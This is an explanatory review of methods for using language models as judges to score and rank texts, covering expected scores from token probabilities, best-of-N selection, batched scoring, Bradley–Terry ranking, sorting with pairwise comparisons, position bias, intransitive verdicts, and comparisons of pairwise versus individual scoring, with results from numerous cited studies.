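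Bunched scores produce ties, and a program then has to order the tied items at random or keep them in their original order. A longer scale doesn't always help, because the judge may not use the extra points. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared pairs of answers using the score the judge was most likely to give each answer. GPT-4o tied on 17% of the pairs with a 9-point scale and 20% with a 99-point scale, while Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell from 35% to 24%.

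### The expected score

A model can give two items the same score even when its probabilities favour one of them. Before a model writes a score, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, so a program can read off how likely each score was. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which keeps only the allowed scores, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and then averages the scores, weighting each by its probability.

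Suppose a judge scores two items from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| Score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The likeliest score is 5 for both, so they tie. The expected scores are

A: 5×0.5 + 4×0.3 + 3×0.2 = 4.3

B: 5×0.4 + 4×0.2 + 3×0.2 + 1×0.2 = 3.6

A now ranks above B, mostly because the judge gave B a one-in-five chance of the lowest score. The choice of score also affects which items pass a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, both items pass if you use their most likely scores, but only A passes if you use their expected scores.

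Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o had tied two answers on the 9-point scale, the expected score favoured the better one 72% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 69%. Expected scores also beat the most likely scores in most of Liu and colleagues' tests of six small judges. However, averaging assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of a scale with verbal descriptions. Averaging also adds little when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one score.

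Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, usually for models that reason before answering. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message users could expect from GPT-5-series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." (Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities.) In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got probabilities from both models by switching reasoning off, but received an empty list after also forcing the answer into a fixed format.

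The alternative is to ask for the score several times, with the temperature above zero, and average the replies. A few replies give only a rough estimate. If the judge draws its scores for A and B at random from the probabilities above, the averages come out as follows:

| Scores drawn per item | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| 5 | 78% | 7% | 15% |

So even with five calls per item, these two would end up in the wrong order about one time in seven. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 calls per solution. With that many, rewording the prompt changed the level of the GPT-OSS judges' scores but hardly changed the order (the rank correlation stayed above 0.9).

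### Good across questions, poor within one

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. This can give a very misleading picture if the judge's job is to pick the best of several answers to one question, a task known as best-of-N selection. Take two questions with two answers each:

| | Reference quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, first answer | 90 | 85 |
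| Easy question, second answer | 85 | 90 |
| Hard question, first answer | 40 | 35 |
| Hard question, second answer | 35 | 40 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.98, yet the judge picks the worse answer for both questions. Its scores reflect that answers to the easy question are better than answers to the hard one, but that doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

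In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from versions of Llama-3.3-70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 without an explanation. Each answer also had a stored reference score, which Landesberg took as given.

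The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 after removing each prompt's average. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves. Recovery was 21.0%, on a scale where 0% is no better than chance and 100% is a perfect choice every time.

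Ties caused much of the loss in accuracy. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In a sample of 500 prompts, two or more answers shared the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per answer cut that to 29%, but accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points. Rescoring just the top two answers when they were close achieved most of that gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

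Rescaling the scores to match the reference levels can't solve the problem, because it never moves a lower score above a higher one. Easy test items can also hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, even though the judge was the same.

Other judges varied widely on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

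| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation was lower within prompts for all five models, but GPT-5.2 still chose well, so the failure isn't inherent to individual scoring. If a model produced the stored reference scores, part of GPT-5.2's lead could come from having similar preferences to that model.

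Landesberg also had GPT-5 directly compare 7,000 pairs of answers. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in choosing the better of two rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference had not, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. The set included 500 very easy pairs, which inflate the result a little.

The advantage of pairwise comparison disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with individual scores and 12.3% with pairs on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with individual scores and 68.6% with pairs on 40 prompts. Pairwise comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the GPT-5 figures are hard to reconcile with the main test, where the same judge's individual scores recovered only 21%. The larger experiment is better evidence that comparison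 can break ties usefully, but it doesn't establish how to choose among four answers.

### Scoring several passages in one prompt

A judge can also give separate scores to several items in the same prompt. This batched scoring lets the judge see the other items as it scores each one. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) tested it on search, with a scale from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer).

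In their longer test, each query had 90 passages, which the judge scored either one at a time or in three batches of 30. The researchers repeated this up to 15 times, shuffling the passages into new batches each time, and averaged the scores. The table shows NDCG@10 as a percentage after one round of scoring and after 15.

| Judge | Legal search, one at a time | Legal search, batched | Web search, one at a time | Web search, batched |
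|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.9 → 46.8 | 43.8 → 51.3 | 69.8 → 73.6 | 70.7 → 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.8 → 43.5 | 34.9 → 41.3 | 66.4 → 68.6 | 63.2 → 71.9 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 41.7 → 42.9 | 44.7 → 49.8 | 67.7 → 69.3 | 68.7 → 72.1 |

With a single round, batching had no consistent advantage. With 15 rounds, it did better in every case here except Claude 3 Sonnet on legal search, and for all three judges on a third dataset, about Covid. Korikov and colleagues think this is because each shuffled batch puts a passage in a new position among new neighbours, so errors from any one arrangement tend to average out. Repeating a one-passage prompt only adds random variation in the reply. For GPT-4o on legal search, the batched average also beat direct ranking, which reached 48.4 with 15 repetitions.

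Fifteen rounds of scoring take 1,350 calls per query when each item is scored separately and 45 when items are scored in batches. Batching also uses about 42% fewer input tokens for GPT-4o on legal search, because the instructions appear three times per round instead of 90. The time saved depends on how many calls can run at once. On a shorter list of 30 passages, separate calls made one after another took 34 to 58 seconds, while a single batch took 2 to 6 seconds.

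Batches can be too large. With all 90 passages shuffled into one prompt, GPT-4o's result on legal search fell to 29.0 with one round and to 45.1 with 15 rounds. Towards the end of the prompt, relevant and irrelevant passages received nearly the same scores.

As in direct ranking, the other items in the prompt can affect a score, but averaging over many shuffled batches seems to correct much of this. Korikov and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100% is perfect. Over 15 rounds, GPT-4o's result on the 90-passage legal lists rose from 20% to 29% when it scored passages one at a time, and from 20% to 36% when it scored them in shuffled batches.

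## How do pairwise verdicts become a ranking, and what if they conflict?

The simplest way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is to count wins. If a judge compares all six pairs of sky answers and makes no mistakes, A wins three times, B twice, C once and D never, so the ranking is A, B, C, D.

### Counting wins

*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) applied pairwise comparison to search. At the time, most open models could not rank a list of passages directly. When Qin and colleagues tried direct ranking on FLAN-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, it often wrote a single label or listed the labels in numerical order. The model could, however, choose between two passages.

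Their program asks about each pair twice, with the order swapped. A passage that wins both times gets one point. If the verdict flips, the program treats the pair as a tie and gives each passage half a point:

score = number of items beaten + ½ × number of items tied

Suppose a judge comparing A with B picks whichever comes first, but judges the other five pairs correctly in both orders. A and B then get 2.5 points each, C gets 1 and D gets 0. The program still has to break the tie between A and B. Qin and colleagues broke ties by keeping the order from the original keyword search. Comparing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, but it stops the order of the prompt from deciding the winner. It can't recover a preference the judge doesn't show, so if the judge always picked the first item, every item would tie.

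### The Bradley–Terry model

Win counts can mislead when items face different opponents. Four wins against weak items may mean less than two wins against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, takes the opponents into account by giving each item i a strength θi. The chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

The stronger item's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two strengths. It is 52% for a gap of 0.1, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3.

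The program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Say A beat B in three out of four comparisons. If A had a 50% chance of winning each one, the probability of those four verdicts would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.063. A 75% chance gives 0.105 and a 90% chance gives 0.073. The best fit is 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 between their strengths. With more items, the program adjusts all the strengths together until each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has been compared equally often, the resulting ranking matches the order by number of wins.

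The model also predicts results for pairs that were never compared. If B also beat C in three out of four comparisons, the two gaps of 1.1 add up to 2.2, so A should beat C about 90% of the time. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and the observed figure was 72%.

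If an item wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite, so software usually adds a small penalty on extreme values. A tie commonly counts as half a win for each side. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports poor Bradley–Terry rankings on data with a large share of ties. But in its simulation with five models, the rankings still had a correlation of 0.8 with the reference when half of the outcomes were ties.

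Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, use nearly the same formula but update the strengths after each comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on human votes about chatbots. They looked at trios in which X had won most comparisons with Y, and Y had won most comparisons with Z. On data from Chatbot Arena, Bradley–Terry ranked 77% of these trios in the order X, Y, Z, against 68% for Elo. Elo was better at predicting new matches there, scoring 0.90 out of 1 against Bradley–Terry's 0.82, because Bradley–Terry overrated some models with lopsided records. Some models in that dataset had about 30 times as many matches as others. On a second dataset with balanced matches, the two methods predicted equally well, and Bradley–Terry gave almost the same order as plain win rates (a rho of 0.98). Someone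 using a language model as the judge can choose the matches and so keep them balanced.

### Ranking with fewer comparisons

Twenty items form 190 pairs, but the 19 gaps between neighbouring items in the ranking fix their relative strengths. Much of the information in the comparisons therefore overlaps, and a random sample of pairs can be enough. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) studied this for human labels in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*. They found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N for N items. By that rule, going from 100 items to 200 takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons, while the number of pairs grows about fourfold.

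In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked language models accurately on two benchmarks with roughly 20% to 30% of the possible comparisons. They saved calls by using fewer questions per pair of models, so their result gives only limited support for skipping pairs. On one benchmark, 100,000 comparisons among 27 models still came to about 285 per pair. Someone ranking 20 essays can't save calls by cutting questions, because each pair of essays provides only one pair of texts to compare.

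How many comparisons sorting saves depends on the algorithm. Comparing every pair in a list of 100 passages takes 4,950 comparisons. In *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026), heapsort, which arranges items in a tree, needed 973 on average for lists of that length. Bubble sort, which steps through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, needed 3,574.

To rank only the top ten passages, Qin and colleagues stopped bubble sort after ten passes. Each pass starts at the bottom of the list and moves the best remaining passage up to its place. The ten passes take at most 990 comparisons in total. The table shows NDCG@10 on two sets of web searches.

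| Method | 2019 queries | 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-UL2, all pairs | 0.724 | 0.707 |
| FLAN-UL2, heapsort | 0.719 | 0.694 |
| FLAN-UL2, ten passes of bubble sort | 0.727 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4, direct ranking | 0.756 | 0.706 |

The cheaper methods lost little or nothing, and a small open model came close to GPT-4. Both models are now long out of date.

The number of comparisons isn't always the right measure of a sorting method's efficiency, because comparisons can be batched and stored results reused. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) counts calls to the model instead, and finds that quicksort suits language models well, since all the comparisons with one pivot can run at the same time.

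The weakness of sorting is that it never rechecks a verdict. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) works out the damage for quicksort with randomly chosen pivots. If each comparison is wrong with a small probability p, the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is about

p × (n² + 3n − 2(n+1)Hn)

where Hn is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n. For 100 items and a 1% error rate, this comes to about 93 pairs. Quicksort makes only about 650 comparisons on such a list, so six or seven wrong verdicts cause all 93 errors, or about 14 each. An item that lands on the wrong side of a pivot also ends up on the wrong side of items it never met. The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair, though, and judges make most of theirs on items of similar quality, where the damage is smaller.

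### Flips and cycles

Verdicts can conflict when a judge changes its choice after the two items swap places (a flip), or when it picks A over B, B over C and C over A (a cycle).

Models often change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. Feng and colleagues had models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts did not match for 25% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama-3-8B.

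In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each item has one win, so win counting and Bradley–Terry both rank them equally. A sorting algorithm hides the conflict because it can return a ranking without comparing every pair. If it compares A with B and B with C, it returns A, B, C. If it compares B with C and then C with A, it returns B, C, A.

Xu and colleagues measured how often verdicts on three chatbots' answers to the same prompt broke transitivity. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 4% of prompts when the chatbots differed widely in quality and 8% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% regardless of how much the chatbots differed. Prompts with a flip had more violations, but some violations remained when no verdicts flipped, so position bias isn't the only cause. Letting GPT-4-Turbo declare a tie increased both intransitivity and position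 bias, which is a reason to infer ties from flips instead.

These conflicts largely cancelled out across all the prompts, and Xu and colleagues found no cycle in GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 chatbots. Small inconsistencies still mattered when they compared every chatbot with the same opponent, as the AlpacaEval benchmark does. When they used each chatbot in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the chatbots held the same place in all 20 rankings. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised Kendall's tau with a human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, after a correction for answer length. A search that starts with opponents near the middle of the ranking and narrows down was nearly as accurate, and needs only five opponents to place a new chatbot among 20.

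Zeng and colleagues counted conflicts in search, where 100 passages form 161,700 trios. They turned every flip into a tie, then counted three patterns. The table gives the average number of each per query.

| Judge | Cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) | Two ties (A ties B, B ties C, A beats C) | One tie (A ties B, A beats C, C beats B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79 | 3,695 | 755 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10 | 4,534 | 199 |
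| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 4,682 | 260 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21 | 8,971 | 672 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 105 | 4,721 | 709 |

Full cycles make up less than 2% of the conflicts for each of these judges. In the largest group of conflicts, the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. This is hard to call an error, because A may be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, with only the difference between A and C large enough for the judge to detect.

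### Repairing the verdicts

Conflicts do the most harm when sorting starts from a bad order. Zeng and colleagues reversed the keyword-search order, so that the most relevant passages tended to start near the bottom. Bubble sort moves a passage up one place at a time, and a single wrong verdict or tie can block it. Its NDCG@10 fell from 0.654 to 0.415 with Llama-3-8B as the judge, and from 0.720 to 0.677 with GPT-4. Heapsort lost much less, falling from 0.685 to 0.659 with Llama-3-8B and from 0.735 to 0.729 with GPT-4, so changing the algorithm partly fixes the problem.

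Their first addition is a worked example in the prompt, which shows the same two passages in both orders with the same passage winning each time. The second uses the model's probabilities instead of its bare verdicts. Suppose the judge favours A by 2 when A comes first, measured in log-odds (the scale of the Bradley–Terry gaps), and favours B by 1 when B comes first. As bare verdicts, these make a flip and therefore a tie. If position bias adds the same amount to whichever item comes first, that amount must be 1.5, and A's real lead is

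(2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5

which gives A a 62% chance of being the better passage. *BayesJudge* estimates a similar bias term for each judge, ranging from −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where zero means no bias.

The next table shows how the two additions changed NDCG@10 with bubble sort on the 2019 web searches.

| Judge | Plain | With example | With averaged log-odds | With both |
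|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.654 | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.715 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.651 | 0.701 | 0.668 | 0.712 |

Averaging helped all seven judges in the study and needs no calls beyond the two that a swap test already makes, but it needs the probabilities, which some providers withhold. The example is less dependable, as it lowered the result for two judges. It improved GPT-4's ranking but turned the model's slight lean towards the second passage into a strong lean towards the first.

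The last remedy merges several finished rankings, for instance by giving each passage points for its position in each ranking (a Borda count). With heapsort on the 2019 searches, merging the rankings of six judges gave an NDCG@10 of 0.750, against 0.742 for the best single judge. On three of four other datasets, the best single judge beat the merged ranking. Merging also made heapsort less sensitive to the starting order, but with bubble sort the merged ranking varied more than those of most single judges. When the starting order was reversed, merging five ranking methods that all used Flan-T5-XXL scored 0.628, while heapsort with pairwise comparison alone scored 0.711. Merging is a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which judge or method is best, but it requires running every one that is merged.

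### Which conflicts cost the most

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that researchers worry too much about most of these conflicts. A judge's flips and cycles mainly involve items of nearly equal quality, and putting those in the wrong order does little harm to a ranking.

The theoretical argument starts from the Bradley–Terry formula. If two items differ in strength by Δ, the expected verdict is e^Δ times as probable as the opposite one, so their log-probabilities differ by exactly Δ. At a gap of 0.1, the expected verdict is only about 1.1 times as probable, so the opposite verdict is hardly evidence of anything. At a gap of 3, the expected verdict is about 20 times as probable, so the opposite verdict is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake.

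This measures how surprising a flip is, which isn't quite the same as how much it damages the ranking. When every pair is compared, any single flip moves one win from one item to another. The difference appears when errors add up. For example, two judges could each compare six items, numbered from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), and get five of the 15 pairs wrong. One gets every pair of neighbours wrong, while the other's five errors are all between items at least three places apart (1–4, 1–5, 1–6, 2–6 and 3–6).

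| Item | Wins with no errors | Wins with neighbours wrong | Wins with distant pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Errors between neighbours nearly cancel. Item 3 wrongly loses to item 4 but wrongly beats item 2, so its number of wins stays the same, and the ranking changes only by a tie at each end. Errors on distant pairs all move wins from good items to bad ones, and here the worst item ties with the second best.

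Brocai and Becker's simulation shows the same effect on a larger scale. They created judges that agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their disagreements fell. The more the disagreements fell on distant pairs, the worse the judge's ranking matched the reference. Agreement of 60% is low, and they found smaller differences between judges at higher agreement rates.

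They then tested six small judges on two sets of 200 school texts. CLEAR contains reading passages that teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding, and ASAP contains essays by tenth-grade students that people had scored from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict in both orders for all pairs, the closest quarter and the farthest quarter, followed by Spearman's rho between its ranking and the human one.

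| Judge | CLEAR: all / closest / farthest | CLEAR: rho | ASAP: all / closest / farthest | ASAP: rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% / 72% / 90% | 0.691 | 79% / 74% / 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% / 66% / 96% | 0.825 | 73% / 62% / 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% / 70% / 92% | 0.755 | 78% / 65% / 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% / 73% / 97% | 0.788 | 83% / 77% / 94% | 0.690 |
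| Gemma-3-4B | 22% / 9% / 46% | 0.676 | 34% / 19% / 53% | 0.668 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% / 57% / 96% | 0.830 | 84% / 78% / 95% | 0.735 |

On CLEAR, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the texts were swapped, yet its ranking was almost as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. All of Gemma's flips favoured the first text, so the swaps turned them into ties that favoured neither text, and the verdicts it kept were enough to produce a rough order. Still, Gemma had the lowest rho on both sets, so the many ties may have made its rankings somewhat worse.

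Every judge produced few or no full cycles. Most of the broken trios had two ties and a win, as in Zeng and colleagues' data. Judges that flipped more also had more broken trios (a correlation of 0.93), so counting broken trios mostly measures flips a second time.

Brocai and Becker compared several consistency measures with ranking accuracy, using the 12 combinations of judge and text set.

| Measure | Rank correlation with ranking accuracy |
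|---|---|
| Consistency on the farthest quarter | 0.897 |
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.559 |
| Consistency on the closest quarter | 0.245 |
| Share of broken trios | −0.608 |

Only the first is statistically significant after a correction for testing several measures. With 12 points, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, so 0.559 doesn't show that overall consistency is useless. The 12 points also come from only six judges, all small, and both text sets come from schools. In practice, finding the farthest pairs requires a human ranking, which could be used to measure the judge's accuracy directly.

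The argument works well for sorting essays of mixed quality into a rough order. It works less well for picking the best of four strong drafts, because every pair is close and flipped verdicts can change which draft wins. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to become more important as judges improve and as people use them to compare leading models.

### Rankings of models, checked against right answers

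Remeli and Hardt tested whether pairwise verdicts rank language models correctly, using five benchmarks with known answers. On each benchmark, they ranked between 10 and 27 models by the share of questions answered correctly. Then they ranked the models again without the answer key. A judge saw two models' answers to the same question and said which was more likely to be correct, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned these verdicts into a strength score for each model. The same judge also marked each answer alone as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows Kendall's tau with the true order, first for pairwise comparison and then for marking alone.

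| Judge | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | SimpleQA (short facts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BBH (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| o3 | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
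| phi-4 | 0.91 / −0.09 | 0.51 / 0.07 | 0.16 / −0.48 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.44 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.62 |

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, pairwise comparison put only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks, but about a fifth on SimpleQA. That is still far better than chance, although this judge could answer only 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions itself. Two other weak judges, phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B, did much worse on SimpleQA.

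Marking alone failed badly with phi-4, but the comparison on SimpleQA wasn't quite even. Phi-4 marked most of the unattempted answers as incorrect, which penalised models for declining to guess, whereas Remeli and Hardt had removed these answers from the pairwise comparisons. In the twenty cases without phi-4, each method did better in ten.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. Using only those pairs still gave an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. One reason tau stayed this high is that weaker models often repeat themselves after giving their final answer. Remeli and Hardt tested the effect by adding such repetition to answers that had none, with o3 as the judge. When both answers were right or both wrong, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time before any repetition was added, 29% after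 it was added to the first answer and 81% after it was added to the second. When only one answer was correct, repetition made no clear difference.

So the judge was partly relying on a sign of weak models instead of checking the answers. That worked here because the models that repeated themselves also tended to make errors. It may not work for models that all stop cleanly, or for one trained to win comparisons, which Remeli and Hardt didn't test. When they added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for answer length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family, the rankings barely changed.

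They had also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes the order easier to recover. Skipping that step on GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. The bigger reason for the good results is probably the number of verdicts. Each pair of models was compared on many questions, often hundreds, so random errors on single questions could cancel out. They are much less likely to do so in a ranking of individual texts, where each pair gets only one or two verdicts.

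## Is comparing two items more accurate than scoring each alone?

The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) traces the use of pairwise comparison in testing AI back to this observation. The same may not be true of language models, since some experiments have found pairwise comparison more accurate and others have favored individual scoring.

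### The limit on a single judge

One argument for comparing pairs is about reliability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine judges score answers from 42 chatbots (14 models, each with three prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public test sets (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth that Anand built from questions on which chatbots differ widely. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistent the differences between the chatbots' average scores would be with a different judge and different questions. The conventional standard is 0.8.

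Luck in the choice of questions averages out. A chatbot that happens to get questions it is good at loses that advantage as the test gets longer. A judge's taste doesn't average out. If a judge likes the way one chatbot lays out its answers, that chatbot gains on question 1 and still gains on question 1,000. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability therefore stops at

σs² / (σs² + σsj²)

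where σs² is the variance between the chatbots (how widely their averages over all judges and questions spread) and σsj² is the variance that comes from particular judges favouring particular chatbots. A judge that is equally strict with every chatbot adds nothing to σsj², because the order stays the same. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer test can't raise the ceiling.

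On MT-Bench, a single judge from the panel of nine had a reliability of 0.46 with 30 questions. Anand's error formula gives about 0.58 for 300 questions, with a ceiling of 0.60 however many questions are added. Averaging two judges halves σsj², which raises the ceiling to 0.75.

| Questions | Ceiling for one judge, panel of nine | Ceiling for one judge, six current models |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
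| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Anand added three of the panel's nine judges to see how much the choice of judge matters: a weak model, an older model, and a duplicate of another judge run through a different provider. The other six are current models, closer to what an engineer would use today. With those six, a single judge can pass 0.8 on every set except MT-Bench.

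For the pairwise test, four judges compared answers from 12 chatbots with GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same 24 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986. The variance between chatbots was 0.080 and the variance from judges' tastes was only 0.001, so the judges nearly agreed on how often each chatbot should win. This may be partly because judges use a scoring scale differently. If one judge gives a weak answer 2 and a strong answer 5, and another gives them 3 and 4, the gaps between their scores differ, but both would pick the same winner.

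The pairwise test was small, with 11 chatbots and 19 questions left after Anand removed incomplete data. The 95% interval for the ceiling ran from 0.934 to 1.000. The chatbots were also easy to tell apart because they ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was between 0.954 and 0.974, and the lower limit of the interval fell to 0.824. Three of the four scoring ceilings with current judges are above that limit. In these data, pairwise comparison therefore has a clear advantage over scoring with a generic rubric and a mixed panel, but its advantage over scoring with good judges and well-chosen questions is much less certain.

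Position bias was also large. A chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and the advantage reached 25 points for one chatbot. Anand collected 53 published claims of a better win rate, and the median improvement was only 7.0 points. If a study shows each pair in only one order, the improvement it reports could easily be due to position bias.

A better scoring method also helped. Anand's main experiment used the same generic rubric for every set. When the same eight judges scored the same chatbots on the same MT-Bench questions using the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. With 30 questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Much of the apparent weakness of individual scoring therefore came from the rubric.

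None of these ceilings measures accuracy. In a separate test on summaries that experts had rated, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of articles from 10 to 50. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The pairwise test had no human judgments to compare against.

### Choosing papers by comparison

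In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to choose among 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They checked both formats against how often other researchers later cited the papers. In the pairwise method, the model compared random pairs of papers, and a Bradley–Terry fit produced the ranking. In the scoring method, three copies of the model reviewed each paper, and a fourth turned the reviews into a score from 1 to 10.

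| Method of selection | Average citations per accepted paper |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 20.00 |
| The conference's human decisions | 19.36 |
| Individual scoring | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

Most of the scores were 6 or 7, which left little basis for choosing between papers.

Scoring used four calls per paper, or about 28,600 in total, while the pairwise method used up to 3 million, roughly 105 times as many. With only about 1,000 comparisons, pairwise selection did little better than chance. Its gains began to slow past 100,000 comparisons, still 3.5 times as many calls as scoring used. Averaging many more scores per paper might have separated some of the 6s and 7s, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

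Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Acceptance brings a paper more readers, which can raise the citation counts of the papers that human reviewers chose. But a famous institution also brings readers, and the pairwise method favoured such institutions. Ten institutions supplied 37.2% of its top picks, compared with 26.7% of the human reviewers'. This preference may have raised the average citations of its picks.

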